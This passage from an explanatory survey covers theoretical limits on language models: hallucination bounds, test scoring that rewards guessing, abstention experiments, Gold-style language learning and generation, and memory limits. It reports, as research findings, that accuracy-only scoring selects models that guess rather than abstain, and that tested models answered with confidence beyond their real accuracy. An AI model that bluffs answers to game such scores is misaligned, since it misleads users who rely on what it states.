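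### From judging statements to generating them

The birthday theorem is a special case of a more general result about a harder-looking task and an easier-looking one. The easier-looking task is to judge whether a given text is valid. Kalai and colleagues divide all plausible texts into a set $V$ of valid ones and a set $E$ of errors. Their test consists half of valid texts, drawn as they occur in real writing, and half of errors, drawn uniformly from $E$. We can use any language model as a judge by accepting a text if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$. If this judge is wrong on a share $\text{err}_{\text{judge}}$ of the test, then

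$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{judge}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

where $\text{err}$ is the probability that the model generates an error. The proof treats the judge's two kinds of mistake separately:

1. Suppose the judge accepts an error. That text makes up $1/(2|E|)$ of the test, but the model generates it with a probability above $1/|E|$. Wrongly accepted texts therefore add at least twice as much to the generation errors as to the judging errors.
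2. Suppose the judge rejects some valid texts, and these have a total probability $b$ in real writing. They make up $b/2$ of the test.
3. Calibration means that the model also gives the rejected texts, valid and invalid together, a probability of about $b$, and at least $b - \delta$.
4. Each rejected text has a probability of at most $1/|E|$, so the valid ones have at most $|V|/|E|$ in total. The remainder, at least $b - \delta - |V|/|E|$, goes to errors.
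5. Adding the two parts gives the formula.

For birthdays, the judge can do no better than a coin toss on the 20% of the test that concerns unseen people, so it is wrong on at least about 10% of the whole test. Doubling this gives the same 20% as before.

Kalai and colleagues explain why $\delta$ should be small in a base model. If the accepted texts had too much total probability, scaling them all down by the same factor would improve the model's predictions, so a model that still allows this easy improvement isn't fully trained. This argument is about what training tends to do, but we can check whether $\delta$ is small in a particular model by comparing how often real and generated texts pass the threshold.

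The general formula also covers errors not caused by missing facts. In the 1980s and 1990s, many language models predicted each word from only the previous two. Such a model can't distinguish "She lost it and was completely out of" from "He lost it and was completely out of", because both end in "out of". If the only possible endings are "her mind" and "his mind", and both beginnings are equally common, the model is wrong at least half the time. A model that uses the whole sentence can tell the two beginnings apart.

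In a more recent example, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten separate times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 each time. The model receives the word in chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE" instead of letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, reliably gets such questions right by spelling the word out first. A better model can therefore remove this error, unlike errors about birthdays that are missing from the training text.

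The bound doesn't explain invented references to books and articles, one of the best-known kinds of hallucination. Authors and publishers list their work in many places, so few references should appear only once, and the guaranteed minimum error rate is close to zero. Kalai and Vempala suggest that the models' limited capacity may be responsible. Errors can exceed a lower bound by any amount, so we can't conclude from a high error rate that the theorem's mechanism caused it.

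### Does calibration matter?

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, ask whether a model could avoid hallucination by giving up calibration. They define innovation as the probability that the model generates a statement absent from its training text. If the training text contains only true statements, a model that hallucinates must innovate. They prove that, conversely, a model that innovates nearly always hallucinates.

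They keep Kalai and Vempala's assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, and assume that at most $K$ statements are true altogether. If $|U|$ is the number of unseen statements, each of these is then true with a probability of at most $K/|U|$. It follows that, with a probability of at least $1 - \eta$,

$$\text{hallucination rate} \ge \text{innovation rate} \times \left(1 - \frac{K}{\eta\,|U|}\right)$$

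For example, if $K/|U|$ is one in a million and $\eta$ is 1%, at least 99.99% of what the model generates beyond its training text is false. Calibration doesn't appear in this formula, so making a model less calibrated without changing its innovation rate doesn't lower the bound.

Whether a model can escape the earlier bound by giving up calibration depends on how it does so, so this does not necessarily conflict with the claim that it can. A model that says "I don't know" about unseen people no longer innovates about birthdays, provided that "I don't know" is in the training text. A model that gives some invented dates higher probability than others may be just as badly calibrated, but it still hallucinates.

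The theorem's conclusion depends mostly on its assumption about unseen statements, which is reasonable for birthdays but false for anything that follows a rule. A model that has learned addition can produce a correct sum that appears nowhere in its training text, and any competent model can put a known fact into new words. Both are innovation under Das and Srivastava's definition, but neither is a hallucination in the everyday sense. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that everything a language model adds to its training text is false.

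Das and Srivastava also ran a small experiment on 2,350 customer reviews. They trained simple models that predict each word from the previous one to six words, and compared the share of generated texts that were new with the share that judges rejected. The two shares were close for all five judges (the researchers and four language models). However, the judges had to decide whether a text could be a review, which tests coherence rather than truth, so a fluent review full of false claims would have passed. The models also hardly generalise at all.

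### When guessing pays

Despite the title of their paper, Kalai and Vempala warn readers not to conclude that hallucination is inevitable. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that it is inevitable only for base models and gives a counterexample for other models. A program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers never hallucinates if it answers only what it covers and replies "I don't know" to everything else. OpenAI's summary for general readers, also titled *Why language models hallucinate*, likewise says that hallucination is not inevitable because models can abstain when they are uncertain.

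Developers train base models further, partly to reduce hallucination, so we need another explanation for why the resulting models still guess. Kalai and colleagues attribute the guessing to how tests are scored. Most tests award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Under this rule, any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Developers choose data, methods and finished models partly by test scores, so they may select models that guess.

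"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines ten widely used tests, nine of which give no credit for "I don't know". The exception is WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users on a scale of 1 to 10. Under its grading instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user should get 3 or 4, and a fair reply with factual errors should get 5 or 6, so "I don't know" may still score lower than a hallucination.

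The traditional remedy is to deduct points for errors, as some school and university entrance exams do. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-L$. An answer that is right with probability $p$ earns $p - (1-p)L$ on average, so guessing beats abstaining when

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Guess if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|
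| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

A test can create the same incentives without deductions by awarding $L/(1+L)$ points for an abstention and none for a wrong answer. For a penalty of $L = 3$, the equivalent reward for abstaining is 0.75 points.

No single penalty for errors suits every question, because inventing the weight limit of a lift does more harm than inventing the meaning of an acronym. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose open rubrics, which state the scoring rule in the question itself. A good model can then guess when there is no penalty for errors and abstain when the penalty is high. They want existing popular tests to adopt open rubrics, because developers give little attention to separate tests for hallucination.

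Two OpenAI models each answered the 4,326 short factual questions in a test called SimpleQA, first with no scoring rule and then with a rule that did not penalize errors.

| Model and instruction | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, no rule stated | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, no rule stated | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told that errors cost nothing | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
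| GPT-5-mini, told that errors cost nothing | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

With no rule stated, o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini, although it gives almost four times as many wrong answers. When both models are told to guess, GPT-5-mini is slightly more accurate. The share of questions GPT-5-mini answered rose by about 62 percentage points, but its accuracy rose by only 5.8 points. Fewer than one in ten of the extra answers were correct, so abstaining had mostly been the better choice.

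### Do models abstain more when errors cost more?

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues gave SimpleQA to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tested a simple way to reduce hallucination, in which the model answers each question twice and abstains if it judges that its two answers disagree. The table gives the results with no scoring rule in the prompt. The rates for wrong answers and abstentions were calculated by subtraction from the published scores, so rounding may put them off by a point or two.

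| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct, with check | Wrong, with check | Abstained, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% | 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% | 46% |

The check reduced wrong answers by about two thirds for three of the models and by one third for Claude Opus 4.5. It also reduced every model's accuracy, so a developer who cares only about accuracy would reject it. The conflict between raising accuracy and reducing wrong answers is less clear between models, since Gemini 3 Pro had both the highest accuracy and the fewest wrong answers.

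The researchers then stated penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 in the prompt. All four models abstained more as the penalty rose. With a penalty of 1, stating the rule raised Grok 4's average score from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18, with smaller gains for the other two. But at penalties of 3 and 9, every model without the check had a negative score, which shows that the models were much too confident. A model that accurately estimated its chance of being right would never score below zero on average, because it could abstain whenever answering had a negative expected score.

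With open rubrics, the check improved every model's score at every penalty, including zero. The result at zero depends partly on a change in the procedure. The rubric at zero penalty ruled out abstaining, so the researchers replaced the instruction to abstain after a disagreement with one to pick the better answer. This is a sensible use of the stated rule, but it means that one version of the check harmed accuracy and a different version improved it.

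The study shows that stating a penalty changes behaviour, and that the choice of score can determine whether a developer adopts a safeguard. It doesn't show how much existing tests have contributed to hallucination. Measuring that would require training similar models under different scoring rules and comparing them. The earlier experiment by Zong and colleagues, in which GPT-5 mini gave far fewer wrong answers after being told the payoffs, also changed only the prompt. Users rarely state a penalty, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, so a model still has to estimate how much an error would matter.

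Newer models don't necessarily abstain more. The blog Live in the Future reports that GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, had an accuracy of 57% on AA-Omniscience, the highest so far on this test of factual knowledge run by the company Artificial Analysis. The blog also gives a hallucination rate of nearly nine in ten, which must be a share of the questions that the model didn't answer correctly. That would mean the model answered about 38% of all questions wrongly and abstained on about 5%. SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience both consist of difficult questions, so results on them are weak evidence of error rates in ordinary use.

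Tsvilodub and colleagues found that models often fail to abstain even after detecting that information is missing. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Just before the first word of each reply, they compared the model's highest score for a word that begins an answer with its highest score for a word that begins an abstention. On questions without an answer, the answering word scored higher 27% of the time on average, ranging from 11% for a Qwen model to 41% for a Gemma model.

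Nguyen and colleagues then identified the parts of each network that influence this preference, typically about 5% of those they examined. Parts in earlier layers tended to push towards answering, and later ones pushed towards abstaining, often too weakly to reverse the decision. A small additional program that read the activity of these parts was right about whether to answer or abstain 12.2 percentage points more often than the model's own preference was. The models therefore didn't fully use the information they contained about which questions were unanswerable.

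### Further training and search

The calibration bound applies directly to a base model that samples its answers, but most people use models with further training. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions show good calibration before reinforcement learning and noticeably worse calibration afterwards. This suggests that $\delta$ may be large in finished models, although the theorems use a slightly different kind of calibration. A large $\delta$ lowers the guaranteed minimum error rate, possibly to zero, but the actual error rate falls only if the further training has replaced guesses with abstentions or correct answers.

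A base model is calibrated if it reproduces the frequencies of real text, including how often people state a birthday. Poor calibration in this sense can be an improvement here. An assistant that follows the threshold rule needs to estimate how likely its own answer is to be right. Kalai and colleagues call a model behaviourally calibrated if it answers when its confidence exceeds the stated threshold and abstains otherwise. A model can do this without imitating the frequencies of its training text.

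Search undermines a different premise, that the model knows only what was in its training text. If the model can find the one web page that gives a person's birthday, it no longer matters how often the birthday appeared in training. Kalai and Vempala point out that even a database built entirely from the training text can help, because looking up a reference is more reliable than recalling it.

Other premises of the bound are too optimistic for real systems, whose error rates can therefore exceed the calculated minimum. Training text contains falsehoods, which models may repeat. Users also ask about obscure people more often, or in stranger ways, than the training text mentions them.

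Web search doesn't prevent all of a language model's errors. Some birthdays aren't on any web page, and search doesn't fix a model's mistakes in counting letters. When a search for a birthday finds nothing, guessing a date still has a higher expected score than saying "I don't know" on a test that scores only accuracy.

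## Learning a language from examples and generating from it

The statistical bounds on hallucination assume that training text follows some probability distribution. An older theory makes no such assumption and concerns a different task, working out what a language is from examples. In 1967, E. Mark Gold proved that this is impossible for many collections of languages. Producing new sentences of the language is much easier, but for many collections that is also impossible if the learner must be able to produce every sentence.

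### Gold's theorem

In this theory, a language is any set of strings, such as the grammatical sentences of English or the even numbers. The learner has a list of candidate languages. An adversary picks one and presents its strings one at a time, in any order and with any repetitions, as long as every string appears eventually. After each string, the learner guesses a language. The learner identifies the language in the limit if all its guesses are correct from some step onwards. It sees only positive examples, meaning nobody tells it which strings don't belong to the language.

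Gold's theorem is that no learner can identify every language in a collection that contains all finite languages and at least one infinite one. Johnson (2004), in *Gold’s Theorem and Cognitive Science*, explains that the proof needs only an endless chain of languages, each contained in the next, and one more language that contains exactly the strings in the chain. Sets of integers can form such a chain. Let

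$$A_i = \{-i,\, -i+1,\, -i+2,\, \ldots\}$$

so that $A_0$ starts at 0 and $A_2$ starts at −2. The collection consists of all these sets and the set $\mathbb{Z}$ of all integers. For any learner, the adversary can proceed as follows:

1. It presents 0, 1, 2 and so on. If this continued forever, the language would be $A_0$, so a successful learner must guess $A_0$ at some point.
2. The adversary then presents −1 and goes on with larger numbers. All the examples now fit $A_1$, so the learner must eventually guess $A_1$.
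3. The adversary presents −2, waits for the guess $A_2$, and continues in this way.
4. Every integer appears at some point, so the language is $\mathbb{Z}$. But the learner has guessed wrongly infinitely often and never settles on $\mathbb{Z}$.

If the learner never makes one of the expected guesses, the adversary stays at that stage forever, and the learner fails on that $A_i$ instead.

As in the sorting theorem, the adversary tailors the bad case to the learner. A learner that always guesses $\mathbb{Z}$ is right about $\mathbb{Z}$ and wrong about every $A_i$. One that always guesses the smallest set in the collection that fits the examples identifies every $A_i$ but fails on $\mathbb{Z}$. The task is difficult because no positive example can refute a guess that is too large.

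Dana Angluin found the exact condition for success in 1980. Every language $L$ in the collection must have a finite subset $T$ such that no proper subset of $L$ in the collection contains $T$. $\mathbb{Z}$ has no such $T$, because every finite set of integers is contained in some $A_i$.

### The argument about children

Children learn their native language mostly by hearing sentences, and many psychologists believe that they get no useful information about which strings aren't sentences. Because this makes children look like Gold's learners, many cognitive scientists have treated his theorem as evidence for inborn knowledge of grammar. If a child could hypothesise any language, the argument goes, the possible languages would include a chain like the one above, and the child couldn't learn from positive examples alone. Children do learn, so something must restrict their hypotheses. They seem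 to need this restriction too early to have learned it, and it seems too complicated to learn. LibreTexts' *Underdetermination and Innateness* calls the puzzle "Gold's paradox", citing Steven Pinker, and presents innateness as one solution.

According to Johnson, many critics of this argument misunderstood the theorem. Terrence Deacon attributed the difficulty of learning to complex sentence structure, but the theorem concerns how the languages in a collection relate to one another. A single language is trivially learnable, however complex, because a learner can always guess it. Fiona Cowie objected that children don't test every logically possible grammar, but the theorem covers every learner, including those with biases, strategies and limited memories.

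Jesse Prinz suggested that children might predict what they will hear and treat a failed prediction as negative evidence. Johnson replies that Gold's theorem also covers such learners. He agrees that this indirect evidence could solve the logical problem of language acquisition, which is how children avoid settling on a language that is too large. He therefore separates that problem from Gold's theorem. By contrast, the psychologist Brian MacWhinney traces the problem to Gold's theorems, as Scholz (2004) notes in *Gold's theorems and the logical problem of language acquisition*.

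Johnson's own objection is that the argument uses "learnable" in two senses. A collection of languages is identifiable, in Gold's sense, if some learner succeeds on every possible sequence of examples, with no time limit. It is acquirable if almost any normal child in a normal environment learns something close enough to the target language within a few years. Children clearly acquire languages, but the theorem is about identifiability, and nobody has shown that human languages are identifiable. Every learner might fail on some bizarre order of sentences. Johnson compares this to Gödel's theorem, which implies that no calculator can compute every truth of arithmetic but causes no trouble for the calculators people use.

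This seems decisive against the argument from the theorem, though children may still have inborn knowledge of grammar for other reasons. Guerzhoy found the same kind of gap, between every possible source and the one that matters, in the proof about human-like intelligence.

Another result in Gold's paper shows how much depends on the adversary's freedom to choose the order of the examples. A single learner can identify every language whose strings some program can list if the examples come in an order produced by a program whose loops all have limits fixed in advance. The learner must be allowed to name a language by giving a program that lists its strings. It goes through the possible ordering programs and guesses the first one that fits all the examples so far. Johnson sees no interesting psychological interpretation of this result.

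### New strings without identification

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, keep Gold's game but change the learner's task. The learner has to output a string from the language that the adversary hasn't presented yet, rather than name the language. Nobody tells the learner whether its outputs are in the language. It generates in the limit if, from some step onwards, every output is in the language and new. They prove that one algorithm achieves this for every countable collection of infinite languages (countable means that the languages can be arranged in a list).

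For the sets $A_i$ and $\mathbb{Z}$, a learner can output a number larger than any it has seen. That number is in every set that fits the examples, so the learner doesn't need to know which set the adversary chose.

Other collections have no such safe choice. Suppose each language is an arithmetic progression, such as 5, 8, 11, 14, ..., plus an arbitrary finite set of other integers. The examples so far might all come from the finite set, so no other number is certain to be in the language. But a learner can take the two largest examples, $i < j$, and output $j + (j - i)$. Once the adversary has presented the whole finite set and enough of the progression, the two largest examples always belong to the progression, and so does the output, though the learner can't determine when this point has been reached.

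The general algorithm works from the list of candidates $L_1, L_2, L_3, \ldots$. At step $t$, it considers only the first $t$ languages:

1. It discards every language that lacks one of the examples.
2. It calls a remaining language critical if that language is contained in every remaining language before it.
3. It outputs a new string from the last critical language.

Suppose the list is $\mathbb{Z}, A_0, A_1, A_2, \ldots$, the target is $A_2$, and the adversary has presented −2 among other numbers. This rules out $A_0$ and $A_1$. $\mathbb{Z}$ is critical because nothing comes before it, and $A_2$ is now critical because $\mathbb{Z}$ contains it. $A_3$ isn't critical because $A_2$ doesn't contain it. So once the algorithm reaches $A_2$ in the list, it outputs numbers from $A_2$. A simpler learner that always used the first remaining language would use $\mathbb{Z}$ forever and might output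 −50.

If the target is $\mathbb{Z}$, the algorithm moves from one $A_i$ to the next as smaller numbers appear. It never settles on $\mathbb{Z}$, but all its outputs are integers and therefore valid.

The algorithm works in general because if a language before the target in the list lacks one of the target's strings, that string eventually appears as an example and rules the language out. After finitely many steps, every remaining language before the target contains the target, which makes the target critical. Any later critical language is contained in the target, so the last critical language is either the target or part of it, and all its strings are valid. Kleinberg and Mullainathan also show how to do this using only questions of the form "Is this string in $L_i$?", by comparing larger and larger finite portions of the languages.

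The result is compatible with the diagonal argument about hallucination because that argument requires one prescribed output for each input, while here any new string of the language is acceptable.

### Demanding breadth

In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) point out that a model that only outputs "I am a language model" never hallucinates. So they ask whether a generator can avoid invalid strings and still cover the whole language. They replace the adversary's sequence with $n$ independent random examples from a distribution that gives positive probability to every string in the target language $K$ and to no other string.

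Let $S_n$ be the set of examples and $\mathrm{supp}(G_n)$ the set of strings that the trained generator $G_n$ outputs with positive probability. A training method is consistent if the probability that $\mathrm{supp}(G_n) \subseteq K \setminus S_n$ approaches 1 as $n$ grows. It achieves breadth if

$$\lim_{n\to\infty} \Pr\left[\mathrm{supp}(G_n) \supseteq K \setminus S_n\right] = 1$$

Together, these two conditions require the generator's possible outputs to be exactly the unseen strings of $K$. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that no training method in a large class satisfies both for a collection of languages that isn't identifiable in the limit.

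The class contains the methods whose generators have a decidable membership problem, meaning that some program can determine from a generator's description whether it has a positive probability of outputting a given string. The trainer doesn't need to have this program. All generators that produce text one token at a time qualify if each token takes a finite amount of computation, because the program can multiply the probabilities of the string's tokens. Language models, including those with a code interpreter, therefore belong to the class.

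The proof turns a generator with breadth into a learner that identifies the language. The argument is short in Gold's setting, where an adversary chooses the examples. At step $n$, the learner combines the generator's possible outputs with the examples seen so far. It compares this set with each of the first $n$ candidate languages on the first $n$ possible strings, and guesses the first candidate that agrees. Once the generator covers exactly the unseen strings, the combined set is the target language. Each wrong candidate earlier in the list differs from the target on some string, so the learner eventually rules it out. A generator with breadth would therefore make it possible to identify collections that Gold and Angluin proved unidentifiable. For the random setting, Kalavasis and colleagues first had to prove that random examples don't make these collections identifiable.

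For the integer sets, we can prove the impossibility without assuming anything about the generator. The adversary presents numbers from $A_0$ until the generator can output exactly the unseen numbers of $A_0$, and so no negative number. It then presents −1 and continues with $A_1$ until the generator can output nothing below −1, and so on. Every integer eventually appears, so the target is $\mathbb{Z}$, but at infinitely many steps the generator can't output any number below some bound. Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024), in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*, use the same collection to show that exhaustive generation, their version of breadth, is impossible.

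Kalavasis and colleagues weakened breadth to let a generator omit finitely many strings of the language. This doesn't help with the integer sets, because at the bad moments the generator omits infinitely many numbers. For other non-identifiable collections, they proved that the weaker requirement is still impossible to meet if the generator's set of possible outputs must eventually stop changing. In *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024), they worked out which collections allow a generator to meet the weaker requirement, with and without that condition.

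Negative examples remove the impossibility. If the learner also learns which strings aren't in the language, it can refute a guess that is too large. For example, learning that −3 is not in the set rules out $\mathbb{Z}$. Gold showed that this information makes every countable collection identifiable, and Kalavasis and colleagues extend the result to generation with breadth. They see this as theoretical evidence for training models on human feedback. But the theorem assumes that the learner eventually gets a correct label for every string, whereas human raters judge a tiny share of possible outputs and sometimes make mistakes.

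### Covering part of the language

A generator might cover a large part of a language even if it can't cover all of it. In *Density Measures for Language Generation* (2025), Kleinberg and Wei measure the part covered by density. They put the strings of $K$ in a fixed order and let $K[n]$ be the first $n$ of them. If $O$ is the set of strings in $K$ that the algorithm ever outputs, its lower density is

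$$\liminf_{n\to\infty} \frac{|O \cap K[n]|}{n}$$

which is roughly the highest level that the covered share of the first $n$ strings stays above once $n$ is large enough. This measure counts the outputs from the whole run, whereas breadth concerns what the generator can output at one moment.

Valid generators can have a density of zero. Suppose the target is $A_0$ and the learner always outputs the number just above the largest example. The adversary can present 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on at every other step, and fill in the gaps on the steps between. The learner then outputs only 3, 5, 9, 17 and so on, and only nine of these numbers are below 1,000. *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025) confirms that Kleinberg and Mullainathan's original algorithm can also have zero density.

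Kleinberg and Wei first found an algorithm that guarantees a density of 1/8. Later work raised this to 1/2 for every countable collection, which *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) describes as the best possible constant. The limit is 1/2 partly because the learner may not repeat examples. The adversary can usually present the earliest string that neither side has used, and so take about half of the strings first. It can present the learner's own outputs at rare intervals to complete the list. Even a learner that knew the language from the start couldn't guarantee more than 1/2.

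With the integer sets, an algorithm can increase its density by risking an error. If the adversary presents the negative numbers in the order −1, −2, −3 and so on, a learner that never goes below the smallest example will never output a negative number. Suppose it instead outputs the number just below each new smallest example, once. If the target is $\mathbb{Z}$, its outputs −2, −3, −4 and so on are all valid. If the target is $A_2$, its only error is to output −3 after seeing −2, and generation in the limit permits any finite number of errors.

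A generator that averages 1/2 can still leave large gaps. "Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation" also considers a local measure, which is taken over stretches anywhere in the ordered language. For some collections, every generator that is eventually valid must leave arbitrarily long stretches almost empty. "Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation" (2026) proves a trade-off between languages in one such setting. If a generator guarantees local density $x$ on one particular language and $y$ on all the others, then $x + y \le 1/2$, so raising the guarantee for that language lowers the highest possible guarantee for the others.

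Density also depends on the chosen order. *Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (2026) interprets the order as saying which strings count as early or important. In the usual order, the multiples of ten have density 1/10 among the positive integers. If we instead repeatedly list nine multiples of ten and then one number that isn't a multiple of ten, the multiples have density 9/10.

Researchers can also relax validity. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) allows a generator to keep making errors at a fixed rate. For every such rate, some collection of languages can be generated at that rate but not at any lower one. A similar result holds for combinations of error rate and density. The paper leaves open when an algorithm can gain breadth by accepting a higher error rate, which is probably the more useful question for developers.

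### What "in the limit" leaves out

A guarantee in the limit doesn't give the number of examples a learner needs. For finite collections of languages, Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that a number of examples fixed in advance is enough. Suppose one language contains the numbers 1 to 10 and all larger even numbers, and another contains 1 to 10 and all larger odd numbers. Any 11 different examples include a number above 10, so the learner can identify the language and generate from it. But this guarantee fails when the adversary may supply a prompt that the learner has to continue. If two languages differ only in their strings that begin with "b", the adversary can present any number of strings that begin with "a" and then use "b" as the prompt, and the learner can't tell from the examples which language's continuations are valid.

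For random examples, Kalavasis and colleagues show that every countable collection of languages has an algorithm that generates without breadth and fails with probability at most $Ce^{-cn}$ after $n$ examples. The constants $C$ and $c$ depend on the unknown distribution. If $C$ is a million and $c$ is 0.001, the bound is at least 1 and so gives no information until $n$ exceeds about 13,800. The value of $c$ could be far smaller, which would raise that threshold.

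Like the diagonal theorems on hallucination, these theorems depend on there being infinitely many strings. A model with a maximum output length can produce only finitely many, and a learner can identify any finite language by guessing that the language consists of the strings seen so far. That guess becomes correct once every string in the language has appeared, though this would take far too long in practice.

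A more practical problem is that the definition of breadth ignores how likely each string is. A language model that samples from its full distribution normally gives every string within its length limit a positive probability. By the definitions, it covers every valid string up to that length but is inconsistent, even if all the invalid strings together have a probability of one in a billion. A valid string counts as covered even if its probability is so low that no user will ever see it. Many systems exclude unlikely tokens, which may remove both invalid strings and unusual valid ones. Kalavasis and colleagues list a probabilistic version of the problem as open, asking how much of the target distribution a generator must miss for a given rate of hallucination. They also cite experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li on small models and artificial grammars as a sign that a good, though imperfect, balance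 is possible.

Real training differs from the theory in other ways too. In these theorems, the learner has a list of candidate languages that includes the true one, and every example is valid. If "valid" means true, nobody has such a list for statements about the world, and training text contains many falsehoods. Most of the theorems also place no limit on the learner's computing time.

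## Limits set by computation and memory

Most theorems about language generation place no limit on the learner's memory or computing time, but every real model has limited amounts of both. Some of the resulting limits apply to language models without any new proof, because they cover anything that stores or processes information.

### Recalling random content

Suppose a model reads a text once and keeps only $b$ bits of information about it, which we call its state. It then has to reproduce $n$ random bits from the text. The state has $2^b$ possible values, and a deterministic model gives one answer for each. It can therefore be right for at most $2^b$ of the $2^n$ possible strings. If all strings are equally likely,

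$$\Pr[\text{all } n \text{ bits correct}] \le 2^{\,b-n}$$

A model with a 1,000-bit state can reproduce 1,010 random bits correctly with a probability of at most 1/1,024. As with sorting, random output doesn't help. Better training doesn't help either, because training ends before anyone draws the bits. The bits don't have to be tailored to a particular model, unlike the bad order in the sorting theorem.

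If the model may get a share $\varepsilon$ of the bits wrong, the limit becomes

$$n \le \frac{b}{1-h(\varepsilon)}, \qquad h(\varepsilon) = -\varepsilon\log_2\varepsilon - (1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon)$$

With 10% errors, a state of 1,000 bits can cover at most 1,883 random bits.

This matters more for recalling passwords and serial numbers, which are close to random, than for recalling prose. Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 that English carries roughly one bit per letter, compared with 4.7 bits for a random letter. An ideal 1,000-bit state could therefore hold about 1,000 letters of English but only about 210 random ones.

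*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* applies a similar counting argument to a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. There are far more functions from questions to answers than models of a given size, so no model of that size matches most of these functions. For example, a billion 16-bit weights can store at most 1.9 billion random birthdays, enough for less than a quarter of the people alive.

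A model whose memory is full could still abstain when asked for a birthday it has not stored, although the survey treats this limit as a source of unavoidable hallucination. Abstaining also takes memory, because the model has to distinguish the people whose birthdays it has stored from everyone else. If it may wrongly treat 1% of the other people as known, this takes about 7 bits per stored person, nearly as much as the 8.5 bits for the birthday itself.

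### The long-context triangle

A standard transformer stores a set of numbers for every token it has read. Its state grows with the text, so the counting argument rarely limits it. Other architectures, such as Mamba, save memory by updating a state of fixed size. *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* presents the choice between them as a trilemma. It claims that no model can have all three of these properties, where $T$ is the length of the text in tokens:

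- Efficiency means that the cost of processing one more token doesn't grow with $T$.
- Compactness means that the size of the state doesn't grow with $T$.
- Strong recall means that the number of facts the model can retrieve grows in proportion to $T$.

The facts are pairs of a key and a random value, scattered among filler tokens. At the end, the model receives one key and has to output its value. If the state has at most $q$ bits and the vocabulary has $V$ tokens, the number of pairs that a model can recall with accuracy $1-\varepsilon$ is at most

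$$n^* \le \frac{q}{(1-\varepsilon)\log_2 V - 1}$$

In one of the paper's examples, the state has 65,536 bits and the vocabulary has 32 tokens. For 90% accuracy, the limit is 18,724 pairs.

The proof is a version of the counting argument and does not assume efficiency. A compact model can't have strong recall however much time it spends on each token, so these two properties conflict without the third, as two do in Venugopal's trilemma.

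The paper offers a model that is supposed to combine compactness with strong recall by keeping a short summary and rereading the whole text when a question arrives. The text sits in external storage, which the paper doesn't count as part of the state here, although it counts an external database elsewhere. The result isn't a trilemma whether or not we count the stored text. If we count it, the model isn't compact. If we don't, the model has all three properties, because the definition of efficiency limits only the computation needed to read each token, and the rereading happens later.

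The definition of strong recall has a separate fault. Each key is a single token and no two keys are the same, so a text can contain at most $V$ pairs. The number of pairs therefore can't keep growing in proportion to the text's length, and even a perfect memory fails the definition. Keys made of several tokens would fix this.

A trilemma does arise in a slightly different setting, where the pairs are on a disk in random order, the model can read the disk but not write to it, and only working memory counts as state. The model can then have any two of small memory, fast answers and reliable recall. Rereading the disk for each question is slow, keeping an index in memory takes up too much of it, and guessing is unreliable. The model can't have all three for long lists, because without an index that grows with the list, the number of places it has to look on the disk grows instead. If the model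 may also write to the disk, it can keep the index there and have all three.

The paper also measured recall in very small models, with two layers and 32 possible tokens. The table shows how many pairs each model could recall with at least 90% accuracy.

| Model | State | Texts of 32 tokens | Texts of 64 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Grows | 10 (the most tested) | 16 |
| Gated linear attention | Fixed | 9 | 4 |
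| Linear transformer | Fixed | 3 | 1 |
| Mamba | Fixed | 1 | 1 |

With 32 possible keys, no model could have come anywhere near 18,724 pairs, so these results don't confirm the bound. The paper takes them as confirmation because all the fixed-state models stayed below 0.1% of it. The limited size of the state doesn't explain the failures either. Nine values carry only 45 bits, and in texts of 32 tokens a Mamba model with a state four times as large also recalled only one pair. These models probably failed because of how they store information or how well they could learn the task.

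The experiments with mixed architectures are more useful to a designer. A four-layer Mamba model recalled one pair. Replacing one of its layers with a standard attention layer raised the number of pairs recalled to seven, and replacing two raised it to ten. The attention layers' memory grows with the text, and the counting argument shows that recalling long enough lists requires such growth.

### One pass through a transformer

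A model may have all the information it needs and still have too few steps to work out the answer. A transformer processes a prompt in a fixed number of layers. Each layer handles all positions in parallel, and each position can draw on information from the others. A longer prompt adds work to each layer but doesn't add layers, so the longest chain of calculations in which each depends on the one before stays the same length.

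In 2023, William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that one pass through a transformer can compute only functions in a class called TC⁰, if the precision of the numbers inside the transformer grows at most logarithmically with the length of the prompt. TC⁰ contains the functions that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can compute using AND, OR, NOT and majority-vote gates.

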